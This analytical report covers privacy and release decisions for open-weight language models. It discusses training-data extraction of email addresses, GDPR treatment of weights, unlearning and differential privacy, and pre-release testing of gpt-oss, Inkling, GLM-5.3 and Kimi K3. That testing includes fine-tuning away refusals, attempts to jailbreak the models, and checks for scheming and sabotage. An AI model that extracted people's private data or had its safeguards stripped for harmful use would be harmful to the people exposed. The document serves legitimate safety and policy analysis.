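Direct measurements of personal data are less complete. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from 2021. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject fields were empty. Averaged over three runs, the answers contained 374 different email addresses that also appear in the emails from the energy company Enron in the model's training data. That is about one address for every 13 prompts, and the attacker didn't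 need to know anything about the people concerned.

GPT-J is a small, old model, and the Enron emails were already public. A single address can also appear in hundreds of headers, so the addresses were easy to extract. Still, they belonged mostly to office workers. BVDW (2025), a German digital industry association, had argued that the known cases of extraction concerned public figures, and that nobody had shown a relevant risk for private details mentioned only in passing. The Enron test makes the claim about public figures hard to maintain, but it provides little evidence about such passing mentions.

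Checking the addresses against the training data was essential, because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. A model can also guess a real address from cues in the prompt. If the prompt contains the name Anna Berg and her employer's name, the model may guess "anna.berg" and the company's domain without having memorised anything. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes tests designed to resist such cues and separates three situations: the attacker has the text that came just before a personal detail in the training data, knows only something about the person, such as a name, or makes a general request for phone numbers.

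*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) cites earlier research in which prompts taken from the training text recovered more personal details than prompts built around a person's name. Longer excerpts can also recover more text. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the extractable share of the book rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The people best able to extract a document about someone may therefore be those who already have part of it, such as a former colleague.

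*Private Memorization Editing* took its test material, including 3,333 email addresses and 4,503 phone numbers, from the Pile, the public dataset on which GPT-J was trained. Researchers still use such old datasets because they can check whether a model's output appears in its training data. Most open-weight models of 2026 were released without their training data. Outsiders can make these models produce phone numbers but often can't tell whether the numbers came from training, so the shortage of confirmed leaks from newer models doesn't prove that they don't leak.

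### Are the weights themselves personal data?

If a model's weights count as personal data under the GDPR, publishing them means publishing personal data, and everyone who downloads them for business may need a legal basis for keeping them. If they don't, the GDPR applies only to what goes into the model and what comes out.

Regulators disagreed at first about whether language models contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI, 2024) concluded that they do not, so merely storing one is not "processing" under the GDPR. It argued that the file contains numbers that encode relationships between fragments of text, and that nobody can open it and find a record about a particular person.

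In December 2024 the EDPB rejected this as a general rule. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and encoding information as numbers doesn't stop it from being about someone. Under Opinion 28/2024, a developer may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract their data from the model directly;
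- that someone could obtain it through prompts, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. They decide case by case, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

The opinion's test is harder for open-weight models to meet than for hosted ones, although it sets no separate rule for them. The Board contrasts a model that only a company's employees can use with one that is open to an unknown number of people using an unknown range of methods. It notes that measures which affect only a model's output may not stop someone with direct access to the model. Testing a model against known attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to predict what strangers will try in future, and can't show that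 the model is anonymous if it has memorised even one person's data.

Not everyone has accepted this. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports the results of a consultation by Germany's federal data protection authority. Opinions ranged from support for a risk-based assessment to one public body's position that a language model is always anonymous.

The court rulings so far come from copyright law. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich, LG München I, decided a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that memorised lyrics are a copy fixed in the model, because simple prompts make them visible again. It also held the operator liable for the output unless the user had provoked it. An appeal is pending.

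In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects the ruling to influence data protection too, especially for companies that use other developers' models. The factual finding counts against the Hamburg view, because if lyrics can be in the weights, an address can be too. But the legal tests differ, since a copyright court needs to find a copy of a work, while a data protection authority needs to find information about an identifiable person.

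The EU's highest court may avoid the issue in its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court in November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The advice is not binding. The case again concerns publishers' rights, not privacy.

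### A change to the GDPR

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would have amended the GDPR to narrow the definition of personal data. Legance (2026), an Italian law firm, explains that the same dataset could then be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the people in it. A model's weights might therefore have been personal data for a developer that still had the training data, but not for a company that downloaded the model. The EU's data protection bodies opposed the change in February 2026.

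According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, on 21 October the member states agreed on their own position, which keeps the existing definition. It would also state explicitly that developers may rely on "legitimate interest" to train on personal data, so they wouldn't need consent but would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights. The position is not law, and the member states still have to negotiate with Parliament. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, before those negotiations.

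KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a clause under which developers could have sensitive information, such as health data, in their training sets only incidentally, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to prevent the data from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. A company that hosts its model can try to do this with a filter, but a developer that publishes weights gives them to third parties and cannot control whether they filter the answers. If a regulator decided that the weights contained such data, it is hard to see how the developer could comply except by not releasing them.

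### Why erasure doesn't reach downloaded copies

The GDPR gives people a right to have false data corrected and, in many situations, to have their data erased. A man who discovers that an open-weight model produces his home address might ask the developer to remove the address.

The developer can delete the page from its dataset, but that doesn't change a model it has already trained. It can block the address on its own website. BVDW recommends this approach for language models in general, by analogy with search engines, because a model contains no separate record to edit. The developer can also alter the weights and publish a corrected version. None of this changes copies that other people have already downloaded.

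The GDPR also requires a controller to tell recipients of personal data when it erases that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. When downloads are unrestricted, the developer doesn't know who the recipients are. It could still contact the large inference providers and ask the hosting platform to replace the file. That would help the man a lot, because most people who use very large models do so through a provider. Each provider may also have its own duties to him, but he would have to find the providers one by one. Derivatives would keep circulating under other names, and the GDPR might not apply to people running the model at home.

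A correction can reveal what it removed. Someone with both versions of the weights can compare the probability each gives to a sentence stating a person's address. If the probability drops sharply for one man's address but hardly changes for his neighbours', the developer probably removed his address on purpose.

The EDPB's opinion suggests that developers let people report memorised data, with steps to reproduce the problem. Such reports at least improve the next model. It also suggests that developers wait for a while between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. For open weights, the waiting period is much more valuable, since a developer can honour an objection completely only before training.

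### Cleaning the data and editing the model

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data, so the easiest protection is to remove duplicates. This works less well when the copies differ slightly, as when fifty websites each reword a story about the same arrest.

Developers can also remove personal details from the training data. The EDPB's draft guidelines suggest leaving out websites that consist largely of such details, filtering text for recognisable patterns, and replacing real details with invented ones. A program can find nearly every email address because they share a format, but it will often miss a description like "the only dentist in the village, who had a breakdown last spring". Removing all names would also leave a model without information about politicians or novelists. Data cleaning therefore reduces how much personal data leaks, but it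 can't guarantee that any particular person's details are protected.

After training, a developer can still try unlearning. *Private Memorization Editing*, for example, uses what the model has memorised to choose which weights to edit, which avoids the expense of retraining. But fine-tuning can often undo unlearning, as it does with dangerous knowledge. A developer may therefore stop a model from revealing an address to ordinary users while leaving it available to anyone determined to recover it, which may be enough for someone whose old address is merely embarrassing.

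### Differential privacy

Only one of the remedies comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

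The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, the record would make no difference. To meet the guarantee, the training program limits how much each record can change the weights, then adds random noise to every update to hide any one record's effect.

Google's VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, is the best-known language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This means that including one sequence in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, plus a negligible amount.

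Suppose a phone number appears in only one training sequence, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to extract it. If those attempts would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the number by luck from a model trained without that sequence, their chance with VaultGemma is at most about 7.4 in a million. The guarantee covers anything the attacker does with the weights, including calculating p directly or fine-tuning the model. This makes it one of the few protections a developer can release with a model that nobody can later remove.

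However, the guarantee applies to each sequence, not each person. If the same number appears in five sequences, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times as likely, which is too high to offer much protection. Developers therefore still need to remove duplicates, and someone whose details appear widely online benefits little from this method.

Training with differential privacy severely reduces a model's quality. The noise that hides individual records also hides rare but useful facts, and Google judged VaultGemma to be about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that such models also make more false statements, which can themselves hurt the people they concern. Developers competing for customers are unlikely to accept such a loss in their flagship models.

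Differential privacy is more practical for fine-tuning, and Bortnikov and Gosten also list it there. A clinic could start from a capable open-weight model and add noise only while training on its own letters. It could treat all of one patient's letters as a single record so that the guarantee covers the patient. This would not protect people in the original training data, or the father in the cardiology letter, whose details reach the model only when his daughter pastes them into a prompt.

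## How developers decide whether to release weights

A developer can't correct or withdraw copies of a model that other people hold, so it has to look for problems before publishing the weights. The best-known precedent is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's next open-weight language model was gpt-oss in August 2025, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

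OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a larger model, and could not take back any of them. Developers now more often release a single model in stages, first letting customers use it on the company's servers and then publishing the weights if no alarming problems emerge. The developer learns more this way because people are using the model it plans to publish, and it can still decide to withhold the weights.

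### Five steps

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should open an advanced model. The decisions that developers have documented, taken together, suggest a sequence of five steps:

1. Estimate the worst that someone could do with a modified copy. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by training the model to be as dangerous as it could make it.
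2. Compare the result with models that people can already download. Thinking Machines Lab's case for releasing Inkling rested mainly on this comparison.
3. Choose a release channel. Z.ai let security partners use GLM-5.3 first and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later.
4. Decide in advance what would stop the release. Meta's rules block a release if the model does too well on simple hacking tasks, until the company has finished harder tests.
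5. Publish the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 days after two governments reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

The fourth step is the least developed. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or which changes should pause a release. It plans to publish its stopping conditions later. Without such conditions, a developer that finds something worrying has to decide how much it matters when the launch date is already close.

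At the third step, developers have options besides a hosted service or a public download. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can still cut off users' access, but the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Another option is to publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

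Hosted fine-tuning is more practical. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it as a stage before release will usually not want to restrict what customers train the model on. The developer wants to see realistic misuse while it can still withdraw access, and a strict filter would hide that misuse.

### gpt-oss: training a model to do its worst

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in computer attacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it.

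Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Stating these assumptions makes the results easier to interpret. Zhang complains that developers routinely leave such assumptions implicit.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model as an attacker might, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which removed almost all of its refusals. Then they trained it separately for each field.

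For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on public and internal sets of specialist questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had its closed model o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The extra training helped considerably. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

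For computer security, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, but this barely improved its results. None of the models tested, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

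OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High capability level in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might increase biological capability slightly, and they report that their findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

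The comparison with other open models was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would presumably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. But the study could also underestimate the worst case, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

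A worst-case test can only use the methods that exist at the time. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people will keep writing better software to run the model with, which OpenAI could not have tested. The study also concentrated on the larger model's peak ability, whereas the New York University researchers built their prototype ransomware around the smaller model. That use depends less on expert skill than on a model being cheap and easy to run.

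### Inkling: a wider range of harms

Thinking Machines Lab ran three kinds of test before releasing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. The staff also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content and with tasks that involved using tools. A third set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

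Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break its own rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

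Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. It reports that these versions provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's account of this work, gives conclusions but no scores, so readers can't judge how close any of the results were.

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be good at dangerous tasks, whereas Thinking Machines Lab describes training its models only to stop refusing. The difference may matter less than it seems, at least in biology, where most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. But Thinking Machines Lab doesn't say whether its altered models had a browser.

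Thinking Machines Lab considered a much wider range of harms. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. It decided that neither would matter much, because people could already download models as strong or stronger in these areas.

That answer depends on how people customise the model after release. The company built Inkling for others to alter, and before release its testers could try only a few of the versions that thousands of users might make. A period of hosted fine-tuning would reveal some of these versions, but the people who intend the most harm would have good reason to wait until they could download the weights.

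### GLM-5.3: a two-week head start

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, and part of that training rewarded the model for finding flaws in software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model got better at finding flaws, as planned, but its ability to exploit them improved much more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai discovered this late; in its own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A developer that had relied on GLM-5.2's safety tests because the underlying model was the same would have missed this increase.

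Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a tiered scheme in which selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Wider access followed, and by late August Z.ai was selling subscriptions and API access but had not yet released the weights.

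The partners could use the two weeks to look for flaws in their own systems, but that is not long to repair them. Anthropic's partners had a head start of about four months with Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the model once the weights were public.

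Outsiders soon found weaknesses in the published model's safeguards, as tests by Fasano and colleagues showed. Z.ai could have found these before release, and perhaps did. But it couldn't have known whether defenders around the world would repair their software faster than attackers learned to use the model, because that depended on thousands of people who did not yet have it. Z.ai could learn little about this from two weeks with hand-picked partners, all of them defenders.

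### Kimi K3: four days between test and deadline

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported in a joint assessment that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from trying to build working attacks or break into a simulated company network. Moonshot published the weights within days of the assessment.

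The finding about safeguards is less serious for an open-weight release than it sounds, because a determined attacker would have removed stronger safeguards too. The results on ability should count for more in a decision about releasing weights. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models but ahead of every earlier open model that the institutes mention.

The assessment was also incomplete because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only some of their tests. They based the model's overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks. AISI planned to run its usual, fuller tests once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release. Moonshot could presumably have avoided this by giving the institutes a suitable copy earlier. The published assessment also covered only cyber, so Moonshot could learn nothing about biology from it.

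Of the four decisions, this one had the most independent published evidence and, as far as the public record shows, the least time to act on it. OpenAI knew the most about what an attacker could get out of its model, but its study describes no period of limited access before the weights were released. A developer could combine a worst-case study like OpenAI's, outside testers with full access, and enough time between the results and the release to call it off.

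### Green, yellow and red

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published the joint framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai, which tries to turn such decisions into a procedure. It asks developers to judge four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to well-resourced groups.
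- **Enabling capability:** what a skilled team could get out of the model by altering it, as opposed to what the released version does.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent harm or recover from it, for example by repairing software or screening orders for genetic material.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. Weights that are too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable in two years if defences improve. This is a sensible way to think about the problem, but Tse and colleagues give no units or formula and ask for a "holistic judgment", so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model.

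The result of that judgement puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm | Publishes the full weights with documentation, and watches for reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts or stages access, for example to vetted researchers, approved downloaders or API customers |
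| Red | The model crosses a "red line" in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't suspend access if it finds that the model belongs in the red zone. For such cases, Tse and colleagues can suggest only wider measures, such as helping others to defend themselves.

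The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Restrictions make the risk of a yellow model tolerable, but most of them end when the weights become public. Developers should therefore not offer the model for unrestricted download until something has changed, such as the evidence about the model or people's defences. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of careful staged release, and report that Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. They don't explain which result showed that full release had become acceptable. Their source is Z.ai's own statement, and three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai.

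One of the framework's more useful rules, as GLM-5.3 shows, is that developers should repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training, the model's tools or the way they release it. The framework does not cover the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. Thinking Machines Lab still had Apollo Research test Inkling for it.

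### Meta's thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers both open and closed models. It sorts them into three levels of catastrophic risk: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is rated "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several listed scenarios, such as a small group with limited skill making a biological weapon. Meta will release such a model only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

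When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, it assumes an attacker could train the model further. It promises to train the model in the dangerous fields first to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Taken literally, these rules would keep almost any high-risk model closed. No safeguard added after training has reliably survived such an attacker, so hardly anything could lower the risk.

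Meta's rules for computer attacks are unusually specific. Meta first gives the model simple challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and won't release it until more realistic tests are complete. This threshold is low, which suits an early warning. If the attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard, a model that succeeds on 13% of attempts will solve about 75% of the challenges within ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

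In the harder tests, a model gets a high result if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish at least once in ten attempts without setting off any alarms. Kimi K3 met the break-in requirement in the governments' simulated attack, but that network had no alarms.

Meta's example for biology suits open weights less well. A model above the moderate level would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on test questions about biological weapons, and 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. These thresholds make sense for Meta's own apps, but they provide little reassurance about open weights because anyone can retrain them.

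Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own framework. The first version of the framework did not require one. In the second version, Meta promises a report on every release of an advanced model, open or closed, and an updated report if it opens a model it had previously kept closed.

Muse Spark 1.2 is an obvious test of the second promise. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta launched it as a closed model in August 2026 and committed to opening the weights five days later. Under the framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the release decision. Patience also mentions a new independent board structure for model releases, which could matter a good deal if the board can refuse a release.

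### How common is this care?

Few developers document anything like these tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones, and they propose "proportional" evaluation to cover these risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

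Casper and colleagues similarly found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't mention testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. They knew of only one leading model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Inkling's developer has since reported doing the same.

A developer may run tests that it doesn't publish, but someone choosing a model for a hospital can't rely on those tests, and other developers can't learn from them. Both reviews predate Z.ai's delay and the joint framework, so practice may have improved since. The four decisions described here are among the best documented, and treating them as typical would make the field look better than it is.

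### Privacy played little visible part

None of the four decisions seems to have depended on privacy. OpenAI's worst-case study covered biology and computer attacks. Thinking Machines Lab lists many harms, from weapons to eating disorders, but mentions no test of whether Inkling reproduces personal details from its training data. Z.ai gave security as its reason for waiting, and the two governments tested Kimi K3 only for cyber risks.

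The frameworks have the same gap. Tse and colleagues mention privacy as a benefit of open weights but don't list leaks from the weights among the risks. Meta may include privacy staff in its risk assessments, but its framework covers catastrophes and leaves other harms to separate procedures. The companies may well check for memorised data elsewhere, but they have not cited any results in their public reasons for releasing a model.

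This omission is strange because the developer cannot withdraw memorised personal data or a dangerous skill once the weights are released, and the personal data is much easier for it to test for. Unlike outsiders, the developer has the training data, so it could take a sample of phone numbers and medical details from it, calculate how likely the model is to reproduce each one, and clean the data and retrain if the probabilities are too high.

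Comparing a new model with existing ones, which was so important in the decisions about gpt-oss and Inkling, would be of little use in judging the risk that a model reveals private records. If a new model can recite one patient's records, the risk to her is no smaller because an older model can recite someone else's.

### Does each release excuse the next?

Each new model can pass a comparison with those already available while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly on the grounds that DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were already public. A year later, when Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling, gpt-oss was one of the models already public.

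Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and call for attention to absolute risk as well. OpenAI first asked whether gpt-oss could reach its High capability threshold, which did not depend on how good DeepSeek's model was. That limits the drift, provided OpenAI keeps the threshold where it is. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, so the threshold may soon matter more than the comparison with other models.

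Thinking Machines Lab calls the comparison "important but not sufficient" and expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It adds that defenders already have to cope with models at least as capable as Inkling. This is a good argument for releasing a model that is clearly behind others, but it doesn't apply to the first model to reach a new level of capability. It also assumes that defenders are managing to cope with the existing models.

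Meta's framework has the best answer, at least on paper, to the problem of earlier releases lowering the bar for later ones. An outcome counts as a catastrophic risk only if people can't bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore measures the danger against a world without such models, however many have already been released. This standard will be difficult to follow when a competitor has already published an equally dangerous model. Meta would then have to withhold its own model and let the competitor gain the users, even though withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

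*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that developers treat equal test scores with an existing model as only one input to a release decision, and also examine whom they would delay by waiting. Some attackers can already use the existing model, so withholding another won't slow them. Others would act only if a model were free and easy to run. A new model that equals Kimi K3 on a test but runs on a laptop could lead many people in this second group to act, even though comparing scores would show no added risk. Developers would also need to consider defenders, since a delay keeps the model from them too.

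### What developers stand to gain

Developers weigh safety test results against business reasons for releasing weights. When Meta announced its return to open weights in August 2026, it also released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 15 gigabytes, small enough for a good personal computer. Patience describes Meta's openness as "a distribution strategy for hardware the company does not control".

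Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave more public-spirited reasons in an essay covered by Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, presented open American models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington for support. These reasons may be sincere, but they also suit Meta, which is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

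A developer can also have both commercial and safety reasons for the same restriction. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that before opening its new models, Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models didn't add new levels of safety risk. When a company has both motives, outsiders can't easily tell whether it held something back because it was dangerous or only because it was commercially valuable.

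Staged release can also serve a developer's commercial interests. Thinking Machines Lab recommends hosted fine-tuning as a stage between API access and open weights, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut people off. It also sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service. Its argument is sound, but a company with a different product might have found other stages more important. Before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody else could host the model, so customers who wanted it had to pay Z.ai. There is no sign that Z.ai delayed the weights for this reason, but such payments mean that a short delay costs a developer very little.

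A long delay harms a developer much more than a short one, because a competitor may publish something similar first and win the users. Zhang notes that competition between companies and between countries discourages any single developer from holding back. A developer that does so loses customers, and Özcan and colleagues point out that another company can still publish, with minimal testing, a model that the first considered too dangerous to open.

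## What governments require of open-weight releases

A law that binds all developers could keep any one of them from losing customers to competitors when it holds back a dangerous model. So far, neither the European Union nor the United States requires official approval before a company publishes weights. Nearly all existing and proposed measures apply to developers, platforms, cloud companies or government agencies, and hardly any would reveal who uses a downloaded copy.

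| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to act | Would it show who runs a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | In force, with exemptions for open-source models | Developers | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | In force, with no open-source exemption | Developers | No |
| US federal testing before release | Voluntary, and reportedly for closed models only | Developers | No |
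| US order against DeepSeek on federal civilian systems | In force | Federal agencies | Only on the agencies' own machines |
| No Adversarial AI Act (US) | Proposed | Federal agencies | Only on the agencies' own machines |
| Ban on American companies hosting Chinese models | Proposed | Platforms and cloud companies | No |
| Mandatory testing of the most capable models, open and closed | Proposed | Developers | No |
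| Export licences for weights not yet public | Proposed | Developers | Only the first recipients |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | No |

### What an open licence excuses in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers any "general-purpose" model that a developer makes available in the EU, and offering it for download is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the law. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

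training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² floating-point operations each, so the law would not normally cover them.

The developer of a general-purpose model has five basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model;
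- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a free and open-source model does not have to provide technical documentation or appoint an authorised representative, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The summary could help people find out whether their data is in the model.

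To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, alter and share the model, and the developer must not make money from access. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a licence that requires payment for commercial use does not qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify either, because large hosts need a separate agreement with the company.

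A developer can also lose the exemption by requiring personal data in return for access. According to PPC Land, this counts as making money unless the developer collects the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A developer could ask for names to keep a risky model away from known abusers, but it would lose the exemption if it then sent those people advertisements. The rule protects users from having to give up personal data for a supposedly free model, but it also gives developers a small reason not to find out who their users are.

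### Large models lose the exemption

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters at a time according to NVIDIA, would cross this threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. A model that uses 20 billion parameters for every token would need about 83 trillion. The threshold therefore mostly applies to models that need a server rather than those that run on a laptop. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

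The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, but it can argue that the model isn't dangerous.

The Commission may therefore hear about a large model before release, but the developer doesn't need permission to publish it. Most duties begin when the developer places the model on the market, as a legal commentary in Huxiu points out. With open weights, that is also when the developer loses control of the copies, so a regulator that finds a problem a month later can't have it fixed for everyone, as it could with a hosted model.

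### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only their changes and the new training data.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens, or 0.05% of the amount used in the original training. Very few, if any, people who upload models without their safeguards to Hugging Face would count as providers under this rule. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also schools and clinics that adapt models to their own work.

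Responsibility can also pass to a business that hasn't changed the model. According to the law firm Freshfields, if an American developer's licence clearly excludes use in the EU and a Berlin company builds the model into a product for European customers anyway, the Berlin company becomes the model's provider under the AI Act.
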